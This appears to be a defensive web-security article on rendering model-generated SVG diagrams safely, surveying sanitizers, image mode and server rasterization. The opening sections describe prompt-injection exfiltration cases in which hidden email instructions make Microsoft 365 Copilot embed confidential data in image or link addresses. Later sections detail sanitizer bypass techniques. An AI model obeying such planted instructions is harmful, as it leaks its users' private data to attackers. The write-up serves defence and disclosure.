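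Converting diagrams on a company's own server keeps the diagram library out of the user's browser, but gives the library access to whatever the server can reach. Snyk tested Kroki, a service that converts text in many diagram languages into pictures. One of these languages, Vega, draws charts from data and can load that data from an address, including that of a file on the machine it runs on.

Kroki's secure mode was supposed to refuse such addresses, but it checked only charts whose data sources were in a list. When Snyk instead gave a single source outside a list, Kroki opened the server's file of user accounts and drew the contents as text in the chart. The attack also worked through GitLab, a site for storing code, when Snyk put the chart in a project's README file on an installation that used Kroki. Kroki's developers fixed the check in version 0.29.1.

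That leak returned the private data as part of the picture, so it needed no script, outside image or click, and sending the user a PNG would not have prevented it. Snyk advises running such services in isolated containers with limited access to files and the network, which would leave little private data for a malicious chart to expose.

### The older attack through Markdown images

Rehberger calls images in Mermaid diagrams a new variant of a familiar attack that leaks data through Markdown images. According to Embrace The Red, the Markdown version dates to 2023, when Rehberger demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and Roman Samoilenko also published on it. Microsoft addressed it first, and fixes followed for Claude, Google's Bard (later Gemini), GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

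Attackers could also use links. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* described an attack in which a malicious email made Copilot search for other messages and put their contents in a link, using invisible characters. Logue's button was a more inviting version of a link like this. In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Willison (2025) described as an extended form of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

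The attack keeps coming back partly because products keep adding new ways to display content. If a developer blocks external images in the code that handles Markdown, a diagram library or an HTML preview may still load them through different code.

Rehberger argues that outside communication is the only condition for this kind of theft that developers can realistically control, because an assistant that reads no private data and no outside material isn't much use. Instead of blocking every request, Google and OpenAI have tried having their products check a search index and automatically open only addresses that are already public. An address the model has just composed from a student's name would not be in the index, so the product would not request it. Rehberger considers this worth copying, though a determined attacker can still get small amounts of data past it.

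The most recent example is from December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything, one of which used an image. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the steps. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden instructions. The victim never opens it, but later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot reads the email while looking for relevant material. Following the instructions, Copilot puts confidential data in the address of an image. When the browser loads the image, Microsoft's own Bing service requests it from the attacker's server, and that request delivers the data to the attacker.

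Bing's part in this matters to anyone who relies on a list of approved image servers. The browser will contact only those servers, but if one of them fetches images from any address on request, data can still reach the attacker through it. Microsoft closed this route on 15 November 2026, and the researchers know of no customers who lost data.

The other two ReLeak attacks worked without displaying anything in the chat. In one, Copilot saved a document containing a link with data embedded in it, and the data leaked when Microsoft's background systems processed the file. In the other, Copilot's tool for running Python code sent the data out directly from a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access.

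## Cleaning SVG before display: Scratch and the PortSwigger tests

Open WebUI's developers fixed their SVG flaw by adding a sanitizer, which leaves the cleaned drawing in the page as live markup. This suits products whose users need to click on or edit a drawing, because the shapes stay in the document tree. But SVG has many places for active content, and researchers keep finding ones that sanitizer developers missed.

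### How a sanitizer works

The crudest sanitizers search for known dangers and delete them. A small package called sanitize-svg looked for literal script tags and event handlers, so an attacker could run script by any method missing from its list. OSV's *CVE-2023-22461* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws, documents the problem.

An allowlist reverses this. The developer lists the elements and attributes that may stay, and the sanitizer removes everything else. For the 3-4-5 triangle, the process goes like this:

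1. The sanitizer parses the text into a tree of elements, much as a browser would.
2. It compares each element and attribute with the allowlist. The polygon, its list of corners and the text labels stay. A script element goes, and so does an event handler.
3. It checks the values of the attributes it has kept. A link's address, for example, may have to begin with `https:`. Some sanitizers also check the styles.
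4. It writes the remaining tree out as text, which the page inserts.

DOMPurify, which the security company Cure53 has maintained since 2014, is the best-known tool for this cleaning. Grida's *Untrusted SVG rendering*, a survey of how design tools handle other people's drawings, describes DOMPurify's SVG setting, which removes scripts, event handlers and embedded HTML, along with the elements most useful for hiding a bad link. It accepts addresses that begin with `http:`, `https:`, `mailto:` and a few other prefixes, but removes the address from a `javascript:` link.

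Those rules would remove the test diagram's script element and event handler but keep the outside image with the student's name in its address. Cure53 built DOMPurify to stop XSS, and an ordinary image request isn't XSS. A developer who installs it with the default settings may therefore consider the diagram safe when it can still leak the student's name.

Other sanitizers treat addresses differently. Cloudflare's svg-hush removes every address on another host, partly to stop outsiders from tracking who views an image, according to its documentation on docs.rs. The PHP library svg-sanitizer can also remove outside addresses, but this option is off by default, according to the library's download page, Packagist's *enshrined / svg-sanitize*. When a developer turns it on, the library cleans styles only on a "best-effort" basis because it doesn't fully parse them. The publishing system TYPO3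 has included the library in its core since version 9, and WordPress and Drupal both have add-ons based on it.

### Where active content hides

Scripts and event handlers are the obvious places to look. Grida lists several others:

- An element called foreignObject can hold ordinary HTML inside the drawing, including frames and images with event handlers. A sanitizer that keeps it has to clean HTML as well as SVG.
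- An animation can change an attribute after the drawing appears, including the address of a link.
- The use element copies a shape from elsewhere. Illustrators use it to repeat a shape within one drawing, but it can also point to another document, whose contents the sanitizer has never seen.
- A style rule can load files from an outside server, as in the font attack on Copilot.

Developers have overlooked all four. SVGO, a program that makes SVG files smaller, has an optional feature called removeScripts, which a developer could reasonably have taken for a sanitizer. OSV's *CVE-2026-84369* (2026) reports that this feature had left executable HTML inside foreignObject elements since version 1.0.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-84370* (2026) adds that it also missed script-running links if the attacker disguised them with namespace prefixes or control characters.

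Even a browser maker missed the danger of references to other documents. In 2022 Firefox was testing a built-in sanitizer, and PortSwigger's *Bypassing Firefox's HTML Sanitizer API* (2022) showed that it left unchanged a use element pointing to a file on another server. Mozilla fixed this about two months after the report. DOMSanitizer, another PHP library, did not inspect the text of style sheets, so an outside address in the styles could still make the browser send a request. GitLab's advisory database lists every version before 1.0.10 as affected.

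Animations are especially hard to sanitize because the link is harmless when the sanitizer checks it, and may have no address at all. The dangerous address is in the animation, as a value that the browser later copies into the link. The sanitizer therefore keeps the link, the animation runs in the student's browser, and a click on the shape runs the attacker's script. Gareth Heyes, a researcher at PortSwigger, described the ingredients of this trick in a January 2020 post on ways of hiding script from web filters (PortSwigger, 2020).

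Six years later the attack still worked against several products. Corgea's *SiYuan has a SVG Sanitizer Bypass via &lt;animate&gt; Element* concerns a note-taking program whose sanitizer removed scripts, frames, embedded HTML, event handlers and `javascript:` links, but ignored animations. The attack also bypassed an earlier fix. In the same year RustSec's *XSS in ammonia via SVG animate and set animation tags* reported the flaw in a Rust sanitizer, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-84371* reported it in sanitize-html, a JavaScript sanitizer. These last two are less serious because they affect only applications that accept animations, and ammonia removes animations unless a developer explicitly allows them.

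### Scratch and its repeated repairs

Scratch, a platform on which children program games and animations, has been through several rounds of this. Its characters and backgrounds can be SVG files, which users draw or upload and then share as part of a project. Displaying these users' SVGs in a browser poses the same problem as displaying a model's. Scratch had more than 70 million registered users, according to *Exploiting Scratch with a malicious image* (2021) by the security company mnemonic.

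Scratch needed to know the size of each drawing, and a browser measures shapes reliably only when they are in a page. Scratch's published source code shows that it put the drawing into the Scratch page, measured it and took it out again. The drawing was live markup only briefly, but that was long enough for an event handler to run.

Scratch's first defence was pattern matching that searched the SVG's text for a script element and emptied it, but left script in other places untouched. According to the public entry for the resulting flaw, CVE-2020-7750, an attacker could insert elements of their choice into the page while Scratch measured the image. This allowed XSS on the website. The flaw was worse in Scratch's desktop program, where mnemonic demonstrated that a crafted SVG could run any code on the user's computer. Scratch's developers fixed the flaw in October 2020, in version 3.17.1.

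Scratch's developers improved their SVG cleaning by replacing pattern matching with DOMPurify. But DOMPurify accepts ordinary web addresses, so a drawing could still load an image from an outside server, which could record the IP address of every child who opened the project. The developers added a rule that removes an address unless it refers to another part of the drawing or contains the image data itself.

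Style sheets could still cause the same leak. A style sheet can import another from any server without using an image element, so the rule for image addresses didn't cover these imports. The developers added a program that parses the styles and removes the imports.

These last two leaks are more serious for a chat product, because a model writes its drawing after reading the conversation and can include details from it in an image address. A Scratch drawing is fixed when its author uploads it, so without script its image address can't include anything about the child who later opens the project.

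### Eight sanitizers, six bypassed

PortSwigger's *Scalable Vector Grief* (2026) reports that Heyes asked ChatGPT for the most popular SVG sanitizers, tested eight in October 2026 and bypassed six. The eight included DOMPurify, svg-hush, svg-sanitizer and sanitize-svg.

sanitize-svg, the package with the incomplete list in 2023, did badly again. Heyes found so many bypasses that the write-up covers only the interesting ones. One of them gets HTML into a drawing without foreignObject. Every element in an SVG file belongs to a namespace, which tells the browser what language the element is written in. The file normally declares the SVG namespace once at the top, but an attacker can declare the HTML namespace on a single element further down. The browser then treats that element as HTML. In Heyes's example it was a frame whose address contained a script. A sanitizer that removes foreignObject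 and assumes that everything left is SVG will miss it.

Two of Heyes's other attacks relied on browser behaviour outside the drawing. In Safari, Heyes got the browser to import a GIF as SVG and run JavaScript from it. In Firefox, a header sent with a file could run JavaScript even though the file itself was harmless XML, the general format on which SVG is based. No sanitizer could find the header attack by reading the file. The attack mainly concerns sites that store uploaded drawings and serve each one at its own address. A chat page that inserts the SVG directly into its document tree doesn't send a separate header for it.

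Six out of eight is a bad result, and it shows that popularity is poor evidence of safety, even among libraries written for this job. It isn't an estimate of how many websites an attacker could break into, because Heyes specializes in this kind of attack, a single bypass was enough to count, and the score gives a neglected package the same weight as one that thousands of sites rely on.

These libraries are unevenly maintained. svg-sanitizer had a bypass in August 2025, which its developers fixed in version 0.22.0, and it has since reached version 1.1.1. According to its Packagist page, it now refuses to parse several kinds of file, including any with more than 4,096 attributes on one element and any whose outermost element is in a namespace other than SVG. Refusing such files is sensible for diagrams, because a harmless diagram has no need for these features and the model can generate another.

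Heyes then tested fifteen HTML sanitizers. PortSwigger's *HyperText Mischief Language* (2026), published on 2 December, calls them "a much tougher nut to crack", probably because more people use and examine them. Some still failed, and one of the attacks relied on a new HTML feature. A sanitizer can therefore become unsafe when browsers change, even if its code stays the same.

### Why clean text can become dangerous again

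That attack was a mutation XSS, in which the sanitizer's output is harmless when parsed by the sanitizer's rules but turns into something else when the browser parses it. This can happen because most sanitizers return text, so the browser has to parse the markup again after the sanitizer has parsed and cleaned it. If the two follow different rules, the student can get a different drawing from the one the sanitizer checked.

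GitLab's *CVE-2025-55166* (2025) explains that the svg-sanitizer library checked link addresses only if the attribute's name was in lower case, so an attacker could avoid the check by putting capitals in the name. The library parses its input as XML, where the capitals make it a different, meaningless attribute. HTML ignores case in attribute names, so the link works when a page inserts the same text into its own HTML.

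DOMPurify had a subtler flaw, CVE-2020-26870, which Grida attributes to the same disagreement between the two parses. The public entry for the flaw mentions nested forms. HTML doesn't allow one form inside another, but an attacker can get a parser to build this arrangement by closing tags in the wrong order. The attack then went roughly as follows:

1. DOMPurify parsed the text and got a mathematical formula that contained a form, with a style sheet inside the form. In HTML, the contents of a style sheet are plain text, so DOMPurify left them alone.
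2. DOMPurify wrote the tree out as text. The tags were now in the proper order, with one form plainly inside another.
3. The browser parsed this text, applied the rule against nested forms and dropped the inner one. The style sheet moved up a level and became part of the formula itself.
4. Formulas use MathML, a markup language with different rules. There, as in SVG, the browser parses the contents of a style element as markup. What had been plain text became an image with an event handler, and the handler ran.

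When DOMPurify checked the markup, the image was still only text in a style sheet, so there was no image to find. DOMPurify's developers fixed this and later added a check on nesting depth, since deep nesting also makes parsers rearrange a tree. In 2024 another attack, CVE-2024-45801, got past the depth check, and they fixed that in version 3.1.3.

A product that accepts only SVG is safer from the first of these attacks, because a sanitizer that allows nothing else would remove the forms and the formula. Other mutations are still possible. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2025-0071* (2025) describes one in ammonia that works only if the developer has allowed SVG or MathML, and a product that displays SVG diagrams has to allow SVG. Cleaning SVG by matching patterns in the text is also vulnerable. CryptoCat's *Better Messages Unauthenticated Reflected XSS in the Live Chat Builder Preview* analyses a 2026 flaw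 in a chat plugin that cleaned icons this way. The browser could parse the cleaned icon back into an element with a live event handler.

One remedy is to skip the second parse by having DOMPurify return the cleaned tree itself, which the page can attach directly to its own tree. This helps only if the cleaning happens in the student's browser just before display, because the browser has to parse the drawing again if the company cleans it on its server or saves the cleaned version as text.

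A CSP can't stop the browser from rearranging the tree, but it gives some protection when a mutation succeeds. If the site forbids scripts written in the markup, the browser will refuse to run the resulting event handler. The same rule blocks the `javascript:` address at the end of an animation attack. svg-hush's developers consider the CSP the main defence and their own sanitizer the backup in case a server fails to send the policy. Grida warns that a site may lose this protection without noticing if it permits scripts in the markup for an unrelated reason.

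### Cleaning a reply that is still arriving

Escape, a company that sells automated security tests, points out that displaying a reply word by word undermines any sanitizer designed to inspect a finished document, because the browser shows parts of the document before it is complete. If the outside image comes early in the drawing, the browser sends out the student's name before the cleaning begins.

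Cleaning each piece of a streamed reply separately is unsafe, because a piece can end in the middle of a tag, and two fragments that look harmless can form a script element when the page joins them. The page could instead clean the whole reply each time a new piece arrives and replace what it displayed before. This is as safe as the sanitizer, but it repeats a lot of work, and the parser may complete an unfinished drawing incorrectly.

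For a diagram, it is simpler to show a placeholder until the SVG's closing tag arrives, then clean the complete drawing and display it once. The only drawback is that the student doesn't see the triangle appear line by line.

Escape also reports a more basic failure, in which pages had no sanitizer at all. Within a few weeks, its testing agent found the same stored XSS in the customer chats of two unrelated companies. Both pages converted the model's Markdown to HTML and allowed raw HTML tags in it. They had a filter for web addresses, but it checked only the attributes on a list of those that contain addresses. The attack got past it by using an attribute that holds an entire document for a frame to display.

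Installing a sanitizer might not have been enough, because it also has to run at the right point. Chat pages often use add-ons that turn parts of a reply into formulas, coloured code or diagrams. If the sanitizer runs after them, it may remove what they produced. Escape describes developers who then move the sanitizer earlier until the feature works again. By then it may run before the page has parsed the HTML, when the dangerous tags are still plain text, so it removes nothing. The sanitizer is still in the code, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the page is protected. Escape sells tests and doesn't name the companies, but anyone can check for this mistake by running the test diagram through the finished page.

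### Why tldraw still chose a sanitizer

Given this record, a developer needs a good reason to display cleaned SVG as live markup. tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, has one because its users paste drawings onto a board and keep working with them. If the browser loaded a drawing in image mode, the application couldn't tell which shape a user had clicked, measure part of the drawing or let the user edit its text.

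Until early 2026, tldraw inserted pasted SVG without cleaning it. According to Grida, the developers considered three other remedies before writing their own. They thought DOMPurify covered more than they needed, removing elements by hand would be error-prone, and a CSP alone wouldn't be enough. tldraw is a toolkit, so each website that uses it sets its own CSP. In February 2026 they added a sanitizer of about 640 lines, with an allowlist adapted from DOMPurify's.

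tldraw's sanitizer handles most of the places where an SVG can hide harmful content. A use element may refer only to another part of the same drawing, and links must begin with `http:`, `https:` or `mailto:`. The sanitizer deletes any animation that would change a link and removes outside addresses from styles. tldraw's developer documentation, *sanitizeSvg*, adds that the sanitizer also cleans any SVG embedded as an image in the drawing. The sanitizer runs whenever a drawing enters the whiteboard, whether the user pastes it, drags it in or replaces a file.

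The sanitizer keeps foreignObject, because some drawings use it for text, and it keeps harmless animations and embedded fonts. These are reasonable choices for a whiteboard, but they mean tldraw has to clean HTML as well as SVG and get the animation check exactly right. Because tldraw wrote its own sanitizer, it also has to respond whenever somebody finds a new bypass, as Cure53 does for DOMPurify's users.

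A maths tutor that lets students drag a corner of the triangle, or click on the hypotenuse to answer a question, has a similar reason to keep the shapes live. If students only look at the triangle, the developers do all this work for a feature the product doesn't use.

### Redrawing the diagram from the application's own shapes

Interactive products have a stricter option: converting the SVG into their own shapes. Figma, a design tool, does this with imported drawings. It creates its own record of each shape it recognizes, discards the original markup and displays only what is in those records. A script has no equivalent in the records, so it is lost in the conversion without anyone having to recognize it as dangerous.

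Converting the drawing is safer than filtering it with an allowlist, even though both keep only recognized content. A sanitizer passes on the attacker's markup with parts removed, so it must correctly predict how a browser will parse the rest. An application that converts the drawing extracts only data, such as the positions of three corners, and writes new markup, so the odd nesting and misplaced tags that mutation XSS relies on are lost.

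The developers still have to encode label text when they write the new markup, and check the addresses if their records can include links or outside images. Penpot, another design tool, converts most SVG elements but keeps in raw form some that it can't convert. Grida notes that anyone assessing the method's safety should consider this exception. Excalidraw, a whiteboard that doesn't need to edit the contents of an imported drawing, avoids both conversion and cleaning by loading the SVG as an image.

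However, conversion loses anything the application has no shape for. A design tool needs hundreds of features to reproduce professional artwork, so the conversion is a large project. Lines, polygons, circles, arcs and text would cover most school geometry diagrams, so a tutoring company could ask the model for a plain list of these elements with their coordinates and never accept SVG from it.

If the company left links and outside images off its list of allowed shapes, cleaning would remove the script, event handler, image and link from the 3-4-5 test diagram, but it would keep the line asking for a password along with the triangle and labels.

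## Loading SVG as an image: what the browser turns off

If students only need to look at the triangle, the page can put the SVG in an img element. The browser then displays it in image mode and doesn't run the script element or the event handler, though both are still in the file. Unlike a sanitizer, image mode doesn't depend on recognizing dangerous content, so a script hidden in a new way still doesn't run.

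### The two secure modes

W3C's *SVG Integration* (2025), a draft standard, divides what an SVG file can do into four features. Three of these are running scripts, loading outside files and playing animations. The fourth is interaction, which includes clicks, links and text selection. The draft then defines modes that turn the features on or off:

| Mode | Scripts | Outside files | Animation | Interaction |
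|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic interactive (an SVG opened as a document) | On | On | On | On |
| Secure animated (an image, where animations can run) | Off | Off | On | Off |
| Secure static (an image, where they cannot) | Off | Off | Off | Off |

The draft is unfinished, and its rules for the img element are only recommendations, because img belongs to HTML, not SVG. But the modes have since moved into the SVG 2 standard, and Bellamy-Royds, who worked on SVG 2, noted that they were written to match existing browsers. WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), the HTML specification that browser makers maintain together, has a binding rule against running scripts inside an image or making it interactive. Browser makers also share a test for this, Chenney's *CSS Image Test*, which loads an SVG containing a script in an img element and checks that the script has no effect.

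Developers should expect an animated SVG to play in an img element. The draft gives img elements the animated mode wherever animations can run, and WHATWG says browsers "should honour any animation". Grida reports that animation never runs in image mode, but this is true only of the static mode.

*Conformance Criteria*, a chapter of W3C's SVG 2, includes a demonstration page that embeds the same smiley face in four ways. The left eye winks by animation, a click on the eyes follows a link, and a click on the face runs a script that widens the smile. In an ordinary object element, all of this works. In a sandboxed frame with every restriction on, only the script fails. In an img element or a CSS background, the eye should keep winking, but clicks should do nothing.

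This also blocks the animation attack that got past so many sanitizers. The animation can still copy a dangerous address into a link, but nobody can click it. Because animations still run, one could change a label from 5 to 6 after ten seconds, which matters if a moderator checks only a screenshot. A draft CSS property in W3C's *CSS Image Animation Module Level 1* would let a page stop or pause animated images.

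The browser may display HTML inside a foreignObject element, but W3C requires it to disable scripts and interaction and block outside files there too.

### Why browsers block every outside file

Firefox's image mode did not always block outside files. Daniel Holbert, the Mozilla engineer who had written that mode, explained the danger in 2011 in Firefox bug 628747, *SVG-as-an-image shouldn't be able to load external resources*. He imagined a forum that accepts SVG files as profile pictures, where a malicious member uploads one containing an image from a server the member controls. Whenever anyone views the profile, that server receives a request and can record the viewer's IP address. The member can also send different pictures to different people, or switch to an obscene one after the moderators have approved the profile.

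Holbert first considered allowing files from the forum's own domain. Another developer pointed out that many sites have an open redirector, a page that forwards the browser to whatever address the link contains. The profile picture could request the forum's redirector, which would send the browser on to the attacker's server. Mozilla therefore blocked all outside files, including those from the same site. It still allowed files embedded in the SVG as text, because the browser doesn't need the network to read them.

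Some developers wanted to relax the rule that stops SVG images from loading other files. In *The SVG &lt;image&gt; element can only be loaded*, Abou-Hallawa (2015) proposed that WebKit, the engine behind Safari, allow files from the same site, so that all of a company's drawings could share one copy of its logo. Philip Rogers objected that spammers had already used SVG images in Gmail to learn when somebody opened a message. Holbert (2015) added an example that doesn't depend on redirects. Some sites serve advertisements from their own domain to get around ad blockers, and if SVG images could load files from the same site, an advertisement could include the user's profile photo. WebKit never adopted the change.

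The same rule stops the test diagram from sending the student's name in an image address. Grida's *Chromium SVG as Image* casts some doubt on this for Chrome. It describes Chrome giving each SVG image its own small page with JavaScript and user input turned off, but it also mentions cross-origin checks on outside files, which would be pointless if none could load. W3C's rule and the tests in the WebKit discussion are better evidence that Chrome blocks outside files, since Chrome loaded none in those tests.

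### Why developers favour it

In October 2024 Simon Willison asked on Mastodon how hard it would be to remove the dangerous parts of untrusted SVG. In *Mastodon discussion about sandboxing SVG data* (2024), he picks the img tag as the best answer. Browsers disable scripts in SVG loaded this way by default, as the specification requires, so the SVG doesn't need to be cleaned first.

In replies copied in *How hard is it to process untrusted SVG data*, Frederik Braun recommended img for anyone who only wants to display the drawing, a sandboxed frame for drawings that need scripts, and a sanitizer for a site that wants to control exactly which elements it accepts.

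Willison also wanted other people to run the software on their own servers. The usual advice is to serve strangers' files from a separate domain, which is a nuisance for a school or a hobbyist to set up. Willison realized the page could avoid this by putting the whole SVG in the img element's src attribute, so no server has to host it.

### From the model's text to an img element

An address that contains a file begins with `data:`, followed by the file's type and its contents. A page can build one for the triangle like this:

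```
const img = document.createElement("img");
img.src = "data:image/svg+xml," + encodeURIComponent(svgText);
img.alt = description;
reply.append(img);
```

1. The first line creates an empty img element.
2. The second encodes the model's SVG and makes it the image's address. The encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in an address. Without it, a colour such as `#ff0000` would break the drawing, because a number sign ends the main part of an address.
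3. The third line adds a written description for anyone who can't see the picture.
4. The fourth adds the image to the chat. The triangle's own elements never join the page's document tree.

Base64 encoding also works, but it makes the text a third longer. The browser's basic function for it, `btoa`, fails on characters such as θ and √, which are common in maths diagrams.

As with sanitizing, the page should wait for the whole drawing. Browsers read an SVG image as XML, which is stricter than HTML, so an unclosed tag or a missing namespace declaration (the line of boilerplate left out of the first example) produces a broken image. Model-written code will sometimes contain these errors. The page can show an error or ask the model to try again, but it shouldn't fall back to inserting the SVG as live markup.

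Larger drawings may need a blob address instead. The page gives the browser the SVG as a block of data, called a blob, and the browser returns a short address for it. MDN's *blob*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, explains that blob addresses can represent much larger files than data addresses. A data address can hold an ordinary school diagram, and it is safer than a blob address if the student opens the picture in a new tab.

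A CSP can then limit which images the page may load:

```
Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' data:
```

This rule allows images from the site itself and from data URLs, and blocks all others. An SVG loaded as an image shouldn't need the rule, but the rest of the model's reply does. Without it, if the reply's Markdown included an image hosted on an attacker's server, the page would request that image, even if it displayed diagrams safely.

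Mermaid has to convert its text to SVG before the page can load the diagram as an image. During conversion, it briefly places the drawing in the page to measure the labels, much as Scratch did. Image mode protects only the final display, so developers should also keep Mermaid's strict setting.

### How the description can reopen the hole

The example creates the element, then sets its address and description as separate properties. Many developers would instead build an HTML tag by joining strings and insert it into the page, which can reintroduce XSS even though the page uses an img element.

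In an HTML tag, quotation marks surround each attribute's value. If the developer pastes the SVG into the image's address without encoding it, its first quotation mark ends the address, and the browser reads what follows as part of the page. Most developers will notice the mistake because it breaks ordinary diagrams.

The description is easier to overlook because it looks like harmless prose. A developer may encode the drawing carefully and then insert the description unescaped, although the model probably wrote both after reading the same worksheet. A quotation mark in the description ends the attribute, and the attacker can follow it with an event handler. The browser attaches this handler to the img element, which is part of the page, so the script runs with the page's origin. Image mode doesn't help, because it restricts only the file inside the element.

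Even a harmless description can break the `alt` attribute if it is inserted into an HTML string without escaping. If the model describes a ramp as 36" long, the inch mark ends the attribute early and the rest of the description is lost. Setting `img.alt` avoids the problem because the browser never parses the value as HTML. Most modern page-building frameworks also avoid it, unless the developer uses their option for inserting raw HTML.

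Encoding a drawing with encodeURIComponent doesn't fully protect a tag built from text. The function leaves apostrophes unchanged, so text in the drawing can break out of an attribute enclosed in single quotation marks.

### The test diagram under all five methods

The table shows what happens to each addition to the 3-4-5 diagram when the page first displays it. The sanitizer is DOMPurify with its default SVG settings.

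| Addition | Live markup | Sanitized markup | Image mode | Sandboxed frame without scripts | Server-made PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script element | Can run | Removed | Does not run | Does not run | Absent, but the converter might run it |
| Event handler | Runs | Removed | Does not run | Does not run | Absent, but the converter might run it |
| Outside image | Browser requests it | Browser requests it | Blocked | Browser requests it, unless a CSP forbids it | Browser makes no request, but the converter might |
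| Link | Works | Works if the address is an ordinary one | Does nothing | Works inside the frame | Absent |
| Password request | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The first cell is marked "can run" because the result depends on how the page inserts the markup. Browsers ignore script elements added through innerHTML, the most common method, but still run event handlers in the same markup. A developer who tests only the script element could wrongly conclude that live markup is safe.

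The sandboxed frame stops scripts as reliably as image mode does, but it is still a document, so its images load and its links work. Clicking the triangle replaces the frame's contents with the attacker's page and sends the attacker whatever is in the link's address.

Only image mode blocks the first four additions without further configuration. None of the five methods affects the password request.

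### When the protection doesn't apply

The restrictions limit what an SVG can do once the browser has it, but they don't stop the browser from fetching it. If the model supplies an address and the page puts it in an img element, the request can carry the student's name to the attacker. The page therefore has to build the address itself, from SVG text it already has.

The iframe, object and embed elements can also display an SVG, but they load it as a document, and MDN's *SVG as an Image* warns that the image restrictions don't apply there. A harmless diagram looks the same in these elements as it does in img. A developer who switched from img to object because a teacher wanted clickable labels would turn scripts and outside files back on.

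The damage a script can then do depends on the SVG's address. If the SVG comes from the chat site or a blob address, the script has the site's origin. A data address is safer. According to Mozilla, browsers treat a document loaded from a data address in a frame as cross-origin, so its script can't read the page around it. Firefox has done this since version 57, and other browsers already did.

### Opening or downloading the picture

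A student who wants a bigger triangle may right-click it and choose to open it in a new tab. The SVG is then a document, and its scripts can run. Willison's demonstration included an SVG with a script that did nothing in the img element but displayed an alert in a new tab. What such a script can reach depends on where the SVG came from:

| Source of the SVG | Origin in a new tab | What a script can reach |
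|---|---|---|
| A file on the chat site | The chat site's | The student's chats and account |
| A blob address | The chat site's | The student's chats and account |
| A data address | A separate one | Nothing on the chat site |
| A file on a separate domain | That domain's | Only what that domain holds |

Hosting is the oldest of these problems. On a W3C mailing list, Amelia Bellamy-Royds (2016) described a user who uploads an attractive SVG someone else shared, then opens it because it supposedly looks better full-screen. Its script could collect the user's private images from the same site and send them to another server. This would be stored XSS, even if the site only displays the file in an img element.

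A chat product that saves diagrams as SVG files can serve them from a separate domain or send a restrictive security policy with each file. AT Protocol's *HTTP requests*, documentation for the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, recommends both. Its example policy for uploaded files is `default-src 'none'; sandbox`. `default-src 'none'` blocks scripts and outside files, and `sandbox` gives the document a separate origin, as a sandboxed frame would.

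Blob addresses are easier to misjudge because they look temporary and local. Kruisselbrink (2016) cites the rule that a blob address has the origin of the page that created it. In 2021 this caught out the developers of Element, the chat program Mozilla used at chat.mozilla.org. Guilherme Keerok reported in *XSS via postMessage in chat.mozilla.org* that another website could send a file to one of Element's helper pages, which made a blob from it without checking its type. The attacker supplied a picture that read "open this image in a new tab", and anyone who did ran the attacker's script.

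Element's developers first replied that messages were safe because a blob's origin had no access to them. Keerok pointed out that the blob had the chat site's own origin. The developers then agreed that the script could read user data and raised the severity. The file was HTML, but an SVG opened from a blob address gets the same origin.

A strict CSP should help, because a document opened from a blob address inherits the policy of the page that created it, but browsers have not always applied that policy. Paradis (2017) reported in *CSP rules ignored when a page navigates to a blob URL* that WebKit dropped it. The researcher s.h.h.n.j.k found in *Blob URLs do not inherit CSP from originating page* that Firefox dropped it when a user pasted the address into the address bar. The researcher had seen a site display uploaded SVGs through blob addresses in img elements, which is the arrangement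 discussed here.

In Willison's test, the script in a new tab opened from a data address had no access to the original page's origin. Browsers also restrict how such a tab can open. Kerschbaumer (2017) explains that Firefox 59 stopped web pages from opening data addresses as full pages, because scammers used them to imitate real sites. Users can still open one by pasting the address, and Thomson's *View SVG Image for images with data URL fails* led Mozilla to allow it from the right-click menu too. The script in that tab can't read the student's account, but the outside image will load, and the request will contain the student's name.

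A page that needs blob URLs can revoke each one as soon as the image has loaded. MDN discourages this because users can then no longer save the image or open it in a new tab. Losing these options is a benefit when the diagram is untrusted, provided the page offers another way to save it.

A button that downloads the original SVG would bypass these protections. If the student double-clicks the saved file and it opens in a browser, the browser can run scripts and load outside files again. The script no longer has the chat site's origin, but the image request can still leak the name. A PNG is a safer download, and the page can make one in the student's browser by drawing the SVG, still in image mode, onto a canvas (an HTML element for pixel graphics) and exporting the result.

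### Heavy files and browser bugs

Loading an SVG as an image doesn't limit how much work the browser has to do to draw it. W3C sets no maximum size for an SVG or number of elements in it. Suppose one group contains ten shapes, a second contains ten copies of the first, a third contains ten copies of the second, and so on. The ninth group contains a billion shapes, although the file is only a few dozen lines long. The browser may freeze while it tries to draw them, and if the site saves the chat, this can happen again whenever somebody opens it.

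A limit on the file's length won't catch this. The page can also limit the number of elements and reject drawings that use copying, which school diagrams rarely need. These checks can be crude, because a mistake means the student doesn't see a picture but doesn't expose the account.

Image mode also depends on the browser enforcing it correctly. Firefox had a flaw in this for more than five years. *SVG-as-an-image sends requests for external files*, a 2016 report by a user called alex, showed that an SVG embedded in an SVG image as a data URL could request outside files. Firefox checked whether the outer document was an image but didn't check the one inside it. Holbert fixed the flaw, CVE-2016-9900, and thought it dated from Firefox 4, when Mozilla first blocked outside files.

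The requests didn't appear in Firefox's developer tools. The reporter found them in a server log, and Holbert, looking in the browser, couldn't reproduce them at first. Anyone running the test diagram should therefore also check the outside server's log.

A flaw in a browser's image mode exposes every site that uses it, whereas a sanitizer flaw affects only the sites that use that sanitizer. But browsers usually update themselves, so one fix protects every site that relies on image mode. With a sanitizer, each site has to install the update.

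### Making the PNG on a server

If a server rasterizes the SVG to a PNG, the browser receives a file with no scripts or links. The PNG is still only a picture when a student saves it, shares it or opens it in a new tab. The company can also display it in places that don't accept SVG.

But some program has to read the hostile SVG first, and that program now runs on the company's server. If it loads outside files, it still sends the student's name to the attacker when it requests the image address in the test diagram. The request comes from the company's network address, which hides the student's location but not the name. The attacker could also point the image address at an internal service, or at a file on the server, as Snyk did with Kroki.

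W3C requires programs that convert SVG to pixels to follow the same restrictions as browsers when they run scripts or load files, but a developer can't assume that a particular converter does. Some products convert drawings on the server with a browser that runs without a screen. If that browser opens the SVG as a document, the SVG's scripts run on the server. The browser should instead load the SVG in an img element on an otherwise blank page, as the student's browser would.

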